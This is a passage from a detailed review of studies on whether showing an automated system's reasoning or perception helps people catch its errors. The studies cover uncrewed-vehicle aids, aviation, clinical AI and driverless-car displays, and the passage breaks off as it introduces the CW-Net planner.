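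Waymo (2024) reported 10 million driverless miles in February 2024, and by 2026 the company's total had passed 200 million. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about two fatal crashes in that distance, with an 11% chance of having none, so deaths alone still provide little evidence. Less serious crashes are more common and allow useful comparisons much sooner. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, three million miles without one would be enough for such a comparison.

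A published record of this kind is much better evidence about the system as a whole than anything one passenger could learn from a screen. It includes failures that don't show up in the picture, such as the collision with the pole. But it is an average over the places and conditions where the fleet has driven, so it helps only with the global judgement.

Records from supervised driving are harder to interpret. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and the operator in the crash had completed it 73 times with the software driving. An operator was on board to take over, so an uneventful trip didn't prove that the software could have managed alone. The 50,000 trips may also have included few people crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk.

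A track record also applies to a particular version of the software. The recall Waymo announced in February 2024 covered the software its cars were running at the time of two earlier collisions, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) defines as any driverless version before the release of 20 December 2023. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) likewise defines the recalled software as versions before 7 November 2024. Waymo installed new software and a new map in all 672 affected cars within 16 days of the collision with the pole. Miles driven before such a fix are still useful evidence, since most of the software may be unchanged. But an outsider usually can't tell how much has changed, and an update can introduce a new fault as well as remove an old one.

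An update makes a car's track record a less reliable guide to how it will drive, so a driver may need a quick way to judge the updated car. Visible mistakes on the display could provide one, as long as the display stays the same. Tesla's version 15 also replaced the display, so a driver who had learned how often mistakes appeared on the old display would have to learn this again for the new one.

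## Whether operators catch more errors when they see the system's reasoning

A display that changes when a system starts to do worse helps only if someone notices the change and acts on it. Much of the evidence on whether people do this comes from studies of jobs that involve supervising automation or taking its advice, such as controlling drones, flying aircraft, running power plants and diagnosing patients. Most participants were students doing simplified versions of these jobs, though some studies recruited professionals.

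### Three levels of transparency

Many of these studies base their displays on a model from *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, which Chen, Procci and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. At the model's first level, the display shows the system's goals and current actions. The second level adds the reasons for them, and the third adds the outcomes the system predicts.

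*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes a study that applied the model's levels to a robot that accompanies a squad. The first level showed the robot's current resources, the second its priorities in following the squad, and the third how its choices would affect its future resources. The model leaves many decisions to the designer, and an earlier review found that researchers had interpreted the levels differently.

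### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments in which an operator picks one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students completed 200 missions each.

The operator sees a map with a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle has three figures beside it: how long it would take to arrive, how easily outsiders could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower is better for all three, and a list shows the percentage weight of each. Yellow symbols mark conditions such as rain. A symbol on a vehicle's route changes one of that vehicle's figures, and the operator can ignore symbols elsewhere. An automated aid recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The operator has 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other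 vehicle, Plan B, and then finds out which was right.

Suppose that arrival time counts for 80% of the decision. An aircraft would take 20 minutes and a boat 24, but rain on the aircraft's route adds 6 minutes, so the boat is the better choice. The aid leaves out the rain and recommends the aircraft. The sparse display shows only this recommendation and the weight the aid gives each factor. The fuller display adds a bar graph of the scores the aid calculated, with a symbol above each bar for every condition it included, and marks which vehicle it scores as better on each factor. Here, the aircraft's bar would read 20 and have no rain symbol above it, so an operator who compared the graph with the map could see that the aid had left out the rain.

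The researchers made the aid's advice wrong on a quarter of the missions by having it overlook a relevant condition, miscalculate the condition's effect, or both. The aid made the same kinds of error on a tenth of the missions where its advice was right, but those errors were too small to change the answer. In 100 missions, the graph would therefore contain an error about 32 times, and the advice would be wrong in 25 of those cases. An operator who found an error still had to work out whether it made the advice wrong.

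This is a nearly ideal test of whether people can use a display, because the graph shows what the aid counted, the aid bases its advice on those figures, and wrong advice always comes with a visible error. Any of these conditions may not hold for a car's screen.

The researchers counted how often people accepted right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice, then used these counts to calculate d′, which here measures how well people told right advice from wrong. d′ rose with the fuller display. People also decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more. But the rise in d′ came from accepting right advice more often, and people rejected wrong advice no more often than before.

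d′ can rise without people catching any more errors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that with the sparse display, people accept 60 of 75 right recommendations (80%) and reject 15 of 25 wrong ones (60%), which gives a d′ of 1.09. With the fuller display, they accept 66 of the 75 (88%) and still reject 15 of the 25, so d′ rises to 1.43. They make six fewer mistakes in 100 missions, but only because they reject fewer right recommendations.

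The operators have also become more inclined to agree with the aid. If that inclination had stayed the same while d′ rose to 1.43, they would have accepted about 84% of the right advice and rejected about 66% of the wrong advice. The fuller display made it possible to catch more errors, but the operators' greater readiness to agree cancelled that gain. People in the real experiment were also more inclined to agree when they had the fuller display.

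In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues on managing uncrewed vehicles, people rejected less of the system's wrong advice when the system was more transparent, and they became worse at telling wrong advice from right.

### Reviews and meta-analyses

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments from Western Australia that compared sparse and fuller displays. On average, the fuller display raised sensitivity (d′), trust and speed, and lowered workload. Operators using it again accepted right advice more often but did not reject wrong advice more often.

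Two of the six experiments were new, with 73 and 88 participants, and neither found a reliable overall difference in d′ between the displays. In the first, people accepted 92% of correct advice with the fuller display and 88% with the sparse one. Each person saw only ten wrong recommendations with each display, so each person's rejection rate was imprecise. The pooled result is more convincing, but it could still have missed a small improvement in catching errors.

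Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments beyond this one task, screening 1,714 search results and keeping 17 experiments. Nine were military, and eight used the three-level model. When people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it, more transparency generally went with better situation awareness and performance, without increasing workload. However, the researchers recorded only whether each study found an improvement and did not combine the effect sizes.

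Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) statistically pooled the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis. Short (2026) gives their main figures in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. Effect sizes of this kind are normally in standard deviations, and a minus sign means a decrease.

| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine work | When the automation failed |
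|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

If error rates follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.99 in routine work means that the average person with more transparency makes fewer errors than about 84% of people with less. When the automation failed, the figure was about 67%, and the effect was less than half as large. People's dependence on the automation also rose with more transparency, by about four times as much during failures as in routine work. The two columns may draw on different studies, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the experiments with uncrewed vehicles.

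In a stricter analysis, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found 46 eligible experiments and grouped them by how many kinds of information they disclosed, so that similar experiments were compared with each other. One of the resulting analyses, described in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, covered ten studies and could not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

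Ten studies with varied results leave a wide margin of error, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of transparency. Rajabiyazdi's method also assumes that the true effect differs from one system to another, so a new display could make performance worse even if transparency helps on average. For example, if the average effect were an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, and the effects in different systems varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, transparency would make performance worse in about one system in five. Sargent and colleagues' larger collection, 81 studies by Rajabiyazdi's count, allows a more precise average, but an average over very different displays and tasks is a poor guide to any particular display or task.

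Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. Such bias would make the published average too favourable to transparency.

Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment with 24 chemical engineering students, who judged whether hydraulic parts needed replacing now, soon or not at all. A machine-learning aid made predictions and displayed the reasons for them as a graph of how much each measurement counted, a set of decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that the reasons improved the students' decisions, trust or workload, though an experiment with so few participants could have missed a modest benefit.

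### Why the results differ

One explanation is that people check an aid more carefully when they expect it to be wrong. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, the aid was right 65% of the time in some blocks of missions and 90% in others, and participants knew which to expect. A fuller display helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one. This is discouraging because people most need help noticing failures when a system rarely fails.

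Short found a weaker sign of the same pattern. In two experiments, 208 and 163 participants decided whether to close a school based on an automated snowfall forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Some also saw the raw data. The data tended to help more when the forecast was less reliable, but these were trends rather than firm results.

In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, the benefit of the fuller display also depended on practice. People who used it in their first 50 missions did no better than those who began with the sparse one. Among people who had already completed 100 missions, those with the fuller display were better at telling right advice from wrong. A short experiment with beginners may therefore miss a benefit that regular users would get.

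*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared time limits of 25 and 12 seconds. People used the aid less accurately under the shorter limit. The fuller display helped overall, but it didn't make up for the lost time. The driver in the earlier example would have even less time, reaching the cyclist in four seconds.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display. The message didn't make them more accurate, but a fuller display did. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that when the system was more transparent, people verified its advice less and their accuracy didn't change. Perhaps seeing the calculation reassures people that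 the advice has already been checked.

People also judge advice by rules they have learned. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concerns an aid that advises a ship's navigator how to avoid a collision. The instructions taught participants to turn right and pass behind the other ship. In an earlier experiment, they often rejected the aid's suggestions to turn left, even though they did better when they followed them. They complied much more once the developers built the rule into the aid's calculations and the scoring. Compliance can therefore change because the advice fits people's expectations better, even if their ability to spot wrong advice stays the same.

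A whole plant is harder to make transparent than one recommendation. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson tested automation transparency in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary, as the automation became more capable, participants who saw more information about it had calibrated trust but performed worst. The display would therefore have seemed successful if only trust had been measured.

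### The Army's study of aviators

The choice of outcome also complicates a recent US Army study. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, they responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. When an automated system estimated that their workload was too high, it took over a task or suggested doing so. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the system would act.

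Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking, monitoring the lights and anticipating events. They recommend leaving such a panel off by default. However, the averages printed in their report don't fit this account well:

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
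| Warning-light score, out of 100 | 65 | 67 |
| Understanding of the situation, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Anticipation of what would happen next, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Each figure is the mean of two sets of sessions, one in which the system took over by itself and one in which the aviator decided. The aviators rated their workload almost the same with and without the panel. With it, they understood the current situation less well but scored higher on average on multitasking, warning lights and anticipation. The report's conclusions come from a more complicated analysis that combines many measures, and the report doesn't reconcile that analysis with these averages. Until someone does, the study is weak evidence either for or against the panel.

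The experiment also didn't test whether the aviators could catch errors in the system's reasoning. The automation did its tasks imperfectly, scoring about 80%, but the researchers didn't plant wrong workload estimates for the aviators to find on the panel.

### A readable model and a biased one

In the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, every wrong recommendation came with a visible sign of the error, such as a missing rain symbol. Other systems can fail while every figure on the display is correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on this case with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, including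 how much it added to the price for each bathroom.

People who saw the formula with only two facts were better at predicting what the model would say, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw the formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The formula was accurate and the arithmetic was right, so to catch the mistake, people had to realise that the apartment was too unusual for the formula. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from how odd the apartment was.

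The people who best predicted the model's output were no better at noticing its mistakes, so a prediction test alone can't show that a display helps people catch errors.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with more realistic stakes. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing problems. For some cases, the clinicians also saw an AI model's diagnosis, with or without a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it.

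Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps. The clinicians also used systematically biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance. So heat maps gave clinicians little protection, if any, against biased models, even when they highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

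A heat map shows where a model found its evidence but not why that place mattered, so the clinician has to work out the reason. A clinician who doesn't suspect bias may think of a sensible reason for an irrelevant highlight, and two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be biased in this way. Operators who compare a bar graph with a map have an easier job, because the missing symbol points to a specific error and the map shows the right answer, but they still caught no more errors on average.

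### Whether anyone looks

People often don't look at the extra information when they have a choice. In both of their new experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose the fuller display on some missions. Participants chose it on only 39% of those missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it caused no delay or significant clutter. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it, while 12 always did. The researchers had expected people who asked for the information to study it properly, but having the choice didn't reliably make participants better at telling right advice from wrong.

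In the first experiment, people tended to ask for the fuller display on missions they had rated as harder, at 5.5 out of 10 on average against 3.9 for the rest. These choices weren't careless, but the aid can be wrong even on a mission that looks easy to the operator. Deducting more from participants' bonuses for mistakes on some missions made no clear difference to how often they asked.

Theories of supervision explain this by the value people expect from looking. Checking a display takes effort, and if someone found nothing in the last 50 checks, the next one hardly seems worthwhile. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a conundrum in which people become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

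Eye tracking supports part of this account. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments in which people worked alongside an automated monitoring system. Those who trusted the system's performance more looked at it less. Trust in how the system worked, or in what its designers meant it to do, showed no such relationship. This correlation doesn't establish whether trust makes people look less or whether looking less gives them fewer reasons for distrust. If both are true, people could gradually look less and less at a display that raises their trust.

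Looking more often isn't always a sign of good supervision, though. In a study by Vogl and colleagues, aviators spent more of their time watching the automated fuel task when the system had taken it over without asking. The researchers interpret this as distrust, but the aviators may have been working out what had just changed.

Airline cockpits provide a test with trained professionals and a display they use on every flight. The flight mode annunciator, a row of short labels above the main flight instruments, shows pilots what the autopilot and automatic throttle are doing, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set speed. Modes can change without the pilot doing anything, and the same control can have different effects in different modes. *Analysis of Pilots' Monitoring and Performance on an Automated Flight Deck* (Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, 2001) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400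 pilots in a full flight simulator.

The pilots watched the aircraft's speed, altitude and heading far more than the mode labels. They often failed to confirm that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed changes the automation made by itself. Relying on speed and altitude is sensible in most conditions, since most problems eventually show up there, but a wrong mode can appear on the label well before it affects the altitude, and a pilot who watches only the altitude misses that warning. Some pilots looked at the label after a change but didn't work out what the new mode would make the aircraft do.

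## Whether drivers and passengers judge a car better when they see what it perceives

Most people who ride in an automated car, unlike airline pilots, get no training on its display. Researchers have mostly studied how untrained people respond to these displays by asking how much they trust the car, how safe they feel and how well they think it detects things. Nearly all of these experiments used a simulated or filmed car, and in several the display was never wrong.

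### Displays without errors

In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017), Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues compared three displays. They parked a Volkswagen in a garage, projected films of city driving onto the wall in front of it, and had 30 people sit in the car and imagine that it was driving itself. The first display was a "world in miniature", a small animated model of the road with nearby vehicles and traffic lights, similar to Tesla's graphics at the time. The second was a cartoon chauffeur who looked at the same objects, and the third was only a pair of indicator arrows.

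After each film, participants filled in a trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 4. The miniature world averaged 2.9, the chauffeur 2.7 and the arrows 2.4, but these differences could be due to chance. Participants clearly trusted the miniature world most only when they compared all three at the end, and 18 of the 30 would have chosen it for their own car. People tend to rank displays when they compare them directly, so these answers may reflect which one they liked best.

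The researchers had driven the routes themselves and animated the miniature world afterwards to match the films. There was no automated system, so the extra trust was in an animation. Participants still judged the "autopilot" by its driving. Some interpreted its caution as uncertainty, while a few thought it was aggressive.

In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (2021), Colley, Eder and colleagues tested displays based on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". In the first of two online experiments, 32 people watched a 50-second simulated ride five times. One viewing had no display. In the others, colours marked the road users, and sometimes the signposts too, either on a dashboard tablet or on the view through the windscreen. The simulation coloured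 every object perfectly.

Trust averaged 4.29 without a display and 5.17 with the fullest windscreen overlay, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants also thought the car detected objects better when they saw that overlay, but their estimates of its detection range hardly changed. One participant felt safer with a display and described being alert at every encounter without one, as a driver is supposed to be in a car that needs supervision.

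*Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) reports a study at the Technical University of Munich that tested what people had noticed and also asked them to rate it. Thirty-two people took four simulated rides of about three minutes each through a city full of hazards, such as children running into the road and drivers ignoring red lights. The car coped with all of them. On two rides, a windscreen display outlined possible threats in yellow and immediate ones in red, used arrows to mark traffic approaching a junction, and drew a bar across the road where the car would stop. Two rides, one of them with the display, were in fog that hid everything more than about 50 metres away.

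The researchers paused each ride several times, blacked out the screens and asked participants questions such as why the car had just slowed down. In clear weather, they scored 70% with the display and 50% without it. In fog, they scored 65% with it and 39% without. Participants also felt safer and less stressed with the display, and trusted the car more. This is good evidence that untrained people can quickly take in what a display shows about the street.

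It is weaker evidence that participants could tell dangerous objects from harmless ones, because they gained points for identifying real threats but lost none for marking harmless objects as threats. A display that made people suspicious of everything would therefore have raised their scores, just as display A in the earlier example raised the number of failures caught without improving d′.

Without the display, participants who rated their own awareness higher tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. With the display, ratings and scores had no reliable relationship overall, and in clear weather the participants most confident that they had perceived everything relevant tended to score slightly worse. This is a reason for caution about studies that measure awareness only through self-ratings, as both of the 2021 experiments did.

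The result in fog also depends on the simulation. The red and yellow outlines marked simulated objects whose positions the software already knew, so fog wouldn't have made them less accurate. Real cameras lose range in fog, and drivers can't check an outline against a street they can't see. Someone who learned from this ride to rely on the outlines might rely on a real system most heavily in fog, when it misses the most objects.

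### Overlays from a real network

For their second experiment, Colley and colleagues filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm and ran a real segmentation network on the film. The network's colouring was imperfect, and the researchers left in the flicker to convey its uncertainty. Forty-one people watched the film of just over three and a half minutes with and without the colours.

Average trust was almost identical, at 3.31 without the colours and 3.32 with them. Yet participants rated the car's object recognition more highly when they saw the flawed colouring than when they saw none. Perhaps the many correctly coloured objects reassured them more than the mistakes worried them. One participant, however, wrote that the colours had revealed "how bad the recognition still works" and that trust had been too high without them.

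Average trust can stay the same even if some people gain trust and others lose it. Everyone also saw output from the same network, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would have trusted a worse one less.

In 2022, Colley and colleagues split 216 people into eight groups. Each group watched the same drive with a different combination of the detection, prediction and planning displays described earlier. The networks that supplied the tints and circles made visible mistakes. The table gives the average ratings that changed most clearly.

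| Rating | Display element | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 5 | Car's planned path | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| "Recognises all pedestrians perfectly", 1 to 7 | Predictions | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Mental workload, 1 to 20 | Predictions | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Too many visualisations, 1 to 7 | Predictions | 2.53 | 4.16 |

The researchers interpret the results as a sign of overtrust. Participants knew little about how such cars work but rated the car highly when they could not see what it perceived, and some ratings fell when they saw imperfect output. Answers to the pedestrian question support this interpretation, since an average of 5.65 means that people tended to agree that the car recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation, which no system does.

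However, the researchers didn't compare anyone's rating with the network's error rate. The predictions also made the view more crowded and harder to follow, and people may rate a car lower because its display irritates them. Participants rated the steering slightly lower when they saw the predictions, although the film was the same. The researchers suggest that a bad impression of one ability spread to the others. Judging the steering by the predictions might be sensible if the car's planner used them, but here the network had only processed a film.

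A planner's mistakes can't explain the fall in trust with the planned path, because those arrows were hand-drawn.

### Spoken explanations that exposed errors

In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) controlled how many errors people could notice. Thirty-nine people in virtual-reality headsets took three rides of about four minutes each as passengers in a simulated driverless car. A voice announced nearby road users and gave reasons for the car's actions, such as "stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane".

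The researchers edited the wording of the explanations for each ride. On one ride, the wording was too vague to expose a mistake, using "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a car, "road user" for a pedestrian and "traffic sign" for a traffic light. On another, the wording was specific and 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, describing a car as a van. On the remaining ride, 12 of the 24 specific explanations were wrong. For example, one described a pedestrian as a cyclist, and another gave "because traffic light is switched off" as the reason the car set off at a green light. None of the errors affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

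Participants rated each ride and pressed a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average per ride | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, 1 to 7 | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety, 1 to 7 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over, 1 to 7 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

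People were clearly more anxious when half the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. They felt no safer with vague wording, which hid every error, than with specific wording that contained a single mistake. Some participants called the vague explanations unintelligible or badly timed, though one thought the car seemed to understand its surroundings better because "vehicle" was always correct.

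Passengers' urge to take over was reliably stronger when the explanations contained 12 errors than when they were vague, but the difference between 12 errors and one could be chance. Omeiza and colleagues conclude that passengers may tolerate errors more than expected. With only 39 participants, though, a real difference of half a point could easily have gone undetected, and seven people mentioned taking over in their comments after the ride with 12 errors, compared with two after the ride with one. Each kind of explanation was also given on a different route through the simulated town, so differences between the routes may have influenced all the ratings.

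### Whether the anxiety was warranted

The car drove safely every time, so the extra anxiety was unwarranted if anxiety should match the danger of the ride. But the passengers didn't know the researchers had made the errors harmless, and they had to judge an unfamiliar car from what they heard and saw.

Suppose that a car with good perception mislabels 5% of what it describes and a car with bad perception mislabels 50%. Hearing 12 mistakes in 24 explanations favours bad perception by

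(0.50 / 0.05)¹² × (0.50 / 0.95)¹² ≈ 450 million to 1

The mistakes might share a cause, which would weaken the evidence, but a passenger could still be confident that this car often mislabelled things. How much that should reduce confidence in the driving depends on which mistakes the car made.

Mistaking a car for a van would rarely change what the planner should do, but mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist could matter more, because software may use the label to predict where someone will go, as Uber's did in Tempe. The traffic light error is the most worrying. The car set off at the right moment, but a system that can't tell a green light from one that is switched off might also fail to recognise a red one. Similarly, one participant wanted more control at traffic lights because they had noticed that a person could judge better whether the lights were working. The published averages combine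 all these errors, so they don't show whether people worried more about the serious ones. Matching each button press to the explanation just before it would help to show this.

The passengers' anxiety rose with the error rate. One mistake in 22 left it about the same as vague wording did, while 12 in 24 raised it by more than a point. This is some evidence of resolution, in the sense used earlier, at least for the accuracy of the labels. The experiment had no dangerous car, so it didn't test whether people can tell a safe car from a dangerous one. A passenger who becomes anxious at every wrong word might have given the same ratings as one who worries only about mistakes that could cause a crash. To tell these passengers apart, researchers would need rides in which a mistake made the car brake late or pull out at the wrong time.

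How much harm unnecessary anxiety does also depends on the person's role. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions. A passenger who does this in a reliable driverless taxi misses the view and gains nothing, whereas a driver who has to supervise the car should be watching the road anyway. Omeiza and colleagues therefore recommend adapting explanations to the audience, since developers and remote operators can use details of errors that a passenger can't act on. But vague wording would keep a passenger calm even in a car with a serious fault.

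### Studies that report only a rise in trust

In *What's Happening*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) built an interpreter that combines a view of the street from above, a map, written explanations and a voice based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Volunteers, all comfortable with autonomous driving, first took simulated rides without the interpreter. The rides included clear weather, rain and snow, and a pedestrian suddenly appearing. At least a day later, the volunteers repeated the rides with the interpreter. The share who gave the car a low trust score (3 or less out of 5) fell from 47.4% to 14.2%.

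Everyone used the interpreter in the second session, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the rides. The two sessions' percentages may also cover different groups. The paper reports 19 usable participants, and the first percentage corresponds to 9 of them, but the percentages from the second session fit a group of 14, with 2 giving low scores. If the five missing people had all given low scores in the first session, leaving them out would have cut the share of low scores from 47% to 29% without anyone changing their mind.

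Even if it were run perfectly, this experiment couldn't show that the interpreter improved people's judgement. For example, passengers without a display might rate their trust in a good car at 60 out of 100 and in a bad car at 55. One display raises trust to 75 in the good car and 70 in the bad one. Another raises it to 75 in the good car but lowers it to 40 in the bad one. Only the second display helps people tell the cars apart, but an experiment with only the good car would find that both raised trust by 15 points. An experiment with only the bad car would make the second display look like a failure because it lowered trust.

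In the interpreter study, the share of people who trusted the view from above in low visibility fell from 73.7% before they used it to 50% afterwards. This might be a sign of calibration, since people were right to trust the view less if it was less accurate in rain and snow. But Luo and colleagues don't report how accurate it was.

Adjusting a display until people trust it more makes this problem worse. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser, a program that searches for the best settings by trying some, collecting ratings and choosing what to try next. It could switch elements such as object colouring and the planned path on or off, and change the size or transparency of some of them. The goals included raising trust and perceived safety and lowering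 mental workload.

Seventy-four people took simulated rides on three consecutive days. Some had a display that the optimiser kept adjusting each day, while others had one that stayed as it was at the end of the first day. In the group whose display kept changing, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, and perceived safety rose from 1.4 to 2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Averaged over the three days, trust was higher in this group than in the group with fixed designs.

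The adjustments changed only the display, so they gave people no new reason to think the car drove better. The extra trust would be welcome if people had started out trusting a good car too little. But the optimiser was given no information about how good the car was, so its goals would have been the same for a bad one. If people rated a display poorly because it revealed errors, the optimiser might select displays that hide them. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only subjective ratings and that the changes could affect how closely people monitor the car. Researchers could instead use the same method to find the display that best helps people predict failures, but the rides would need to include some failures.

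The 2026 paper also states that the 2022 experiment found that the planned path increased trust, but the figures in the 2022 paper show the opposite.

### Short rides without dangerous mistakes

None of these papers reports a ride in which the car's own mistake led to dangerous driving. The table compares what each experiment could test.

| Study | Main exposure | Errors on the display | Measures besides ratings |
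|---|---|---|---|
| Haeuslschmid and colleagues | 7 minutes per display | None | None |
| Lindemann and colleagues | Two 3-minute rides with the display | None | Questions about the street |
| Colley and colleagues (2021) | 50 seconds per display, then 3.6 minutes | None, then real | Estimated detection range |
| Colley and colleagues (2022) | One film | Real | None |
| Omeiza and colleagues | 4 minutes per ride | Scripted | Button presses and gaze |
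| Luo and colleagues | Three 5-minute rides | Not reported | None |
| Colley and colleagues (2026) | A 3-minute ride on each of 3 days | Not reported | None |

After a few minutes with a display, people have only a first impression of it. After a month, they may stop noticing a flickering colour, or may learn which kinds of flicker matter. The 2026 experiment lasted three days, which is still short compared with the months an owner spends with a car. Mental workload fell mainly between the first and second days, which the researchers attribute partly to novelty.

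Films and simulators also remove the danger that makes trust matter. Haeuslschmid and colleagues point out that their participants knew they were safe, even though some said it felt like riding in an automated car. Colley and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in real vehicles on real roads, by Flohr and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, as support for showing what the car detects and plans. Flohr and colleagues ran a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person secretly plays the part of the automation. The ride is more realistic, but the passengers are judging a human driver.

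Most of the participants were also young, with average ages between 26 and 28 in five of the experiments above. All of them were effectively passengers. The steering wheel in the Munich simulator did nothing, and Omeiza and colleagues asked about the urge to take over because nobody could do it. The experiments therefore can't show whether a display helps a supervising driver take the wheel when, and only when, it is necessary.

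### The cost of looking

A supervising driver also has to look away from the road to check a screen. At 14 metres per second, the car travels 14 metres during a one-second glance. In the earlier invented example, the car's generated picture omitted 36 of 1,000 cyclists, and the car had failed to register six of those 36. A driver who glanced at the screen for one second per cyclist would spend almost 17 minutes looking away from the road to find those six. Each glance would also come at a bad moment, as the car was approaching a cyclist.

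The first of the 2021 experiments gives some indirect evidence of this drawback. Participants rated their mental workload at about 7.4 out of 20 when the tablet marked only road users, and 5.7 with the fullest windscreen overlay. Some complained that the tablet was too distracting. They only had to watch, so the drawback may be greater for a driver who has to be ready to steer.

Omeiza and colleagues tracked passengers' eyes, though their explanations were spoken and there was no screen to check. They compared each passenger's gaze with that of a researcher who kept watching the lane ahead and the road users that the voice mentioned. On average, passengers' gaze was closest to the researcher's on the ride with 12 errors and furthest from it on the ride with one. This would fit the participant who stopped looking at the buildings so they could keep watch. But the comparison relies on one researcher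 who already knew the routes, and Omeiza and colleagues suggest instead that the errors drew attention to the wrong things.

A windscreen overlay lets drivers keep looking ahead, but it can hold their attention so strongly that they miss other things, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Lindemann and colleagues considered this less of a concern because their car needed no help from the driver. In a supervised car it could be dangerous, because the driver most needs to notice a cyclist the car has missed, and the overlay won't outline that cyclist.

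Speech leaves the eyes free but takes time. An explanation such as "stopping because motorbike is crossing my lane" takes about three seconds to say, and the driver in the original example would reach the cyclist in four seconds.

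## A planner made to decide through readable concepts

In the experiments with passengers, no car's planner made a dangerous mistake. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have since tested a display on a real car whose planner chose paths that would have hit a cyclist. The display lists concepts such as "close to cyclist", each with a percentage, and the planner has to use those concepts to choose its path. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. Nature published a version of the paper with further studies in September 2026.

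### How the planner chooses a path

The original planner receives road users, a map and a route from the rest of the car's software. It then takes four steps:

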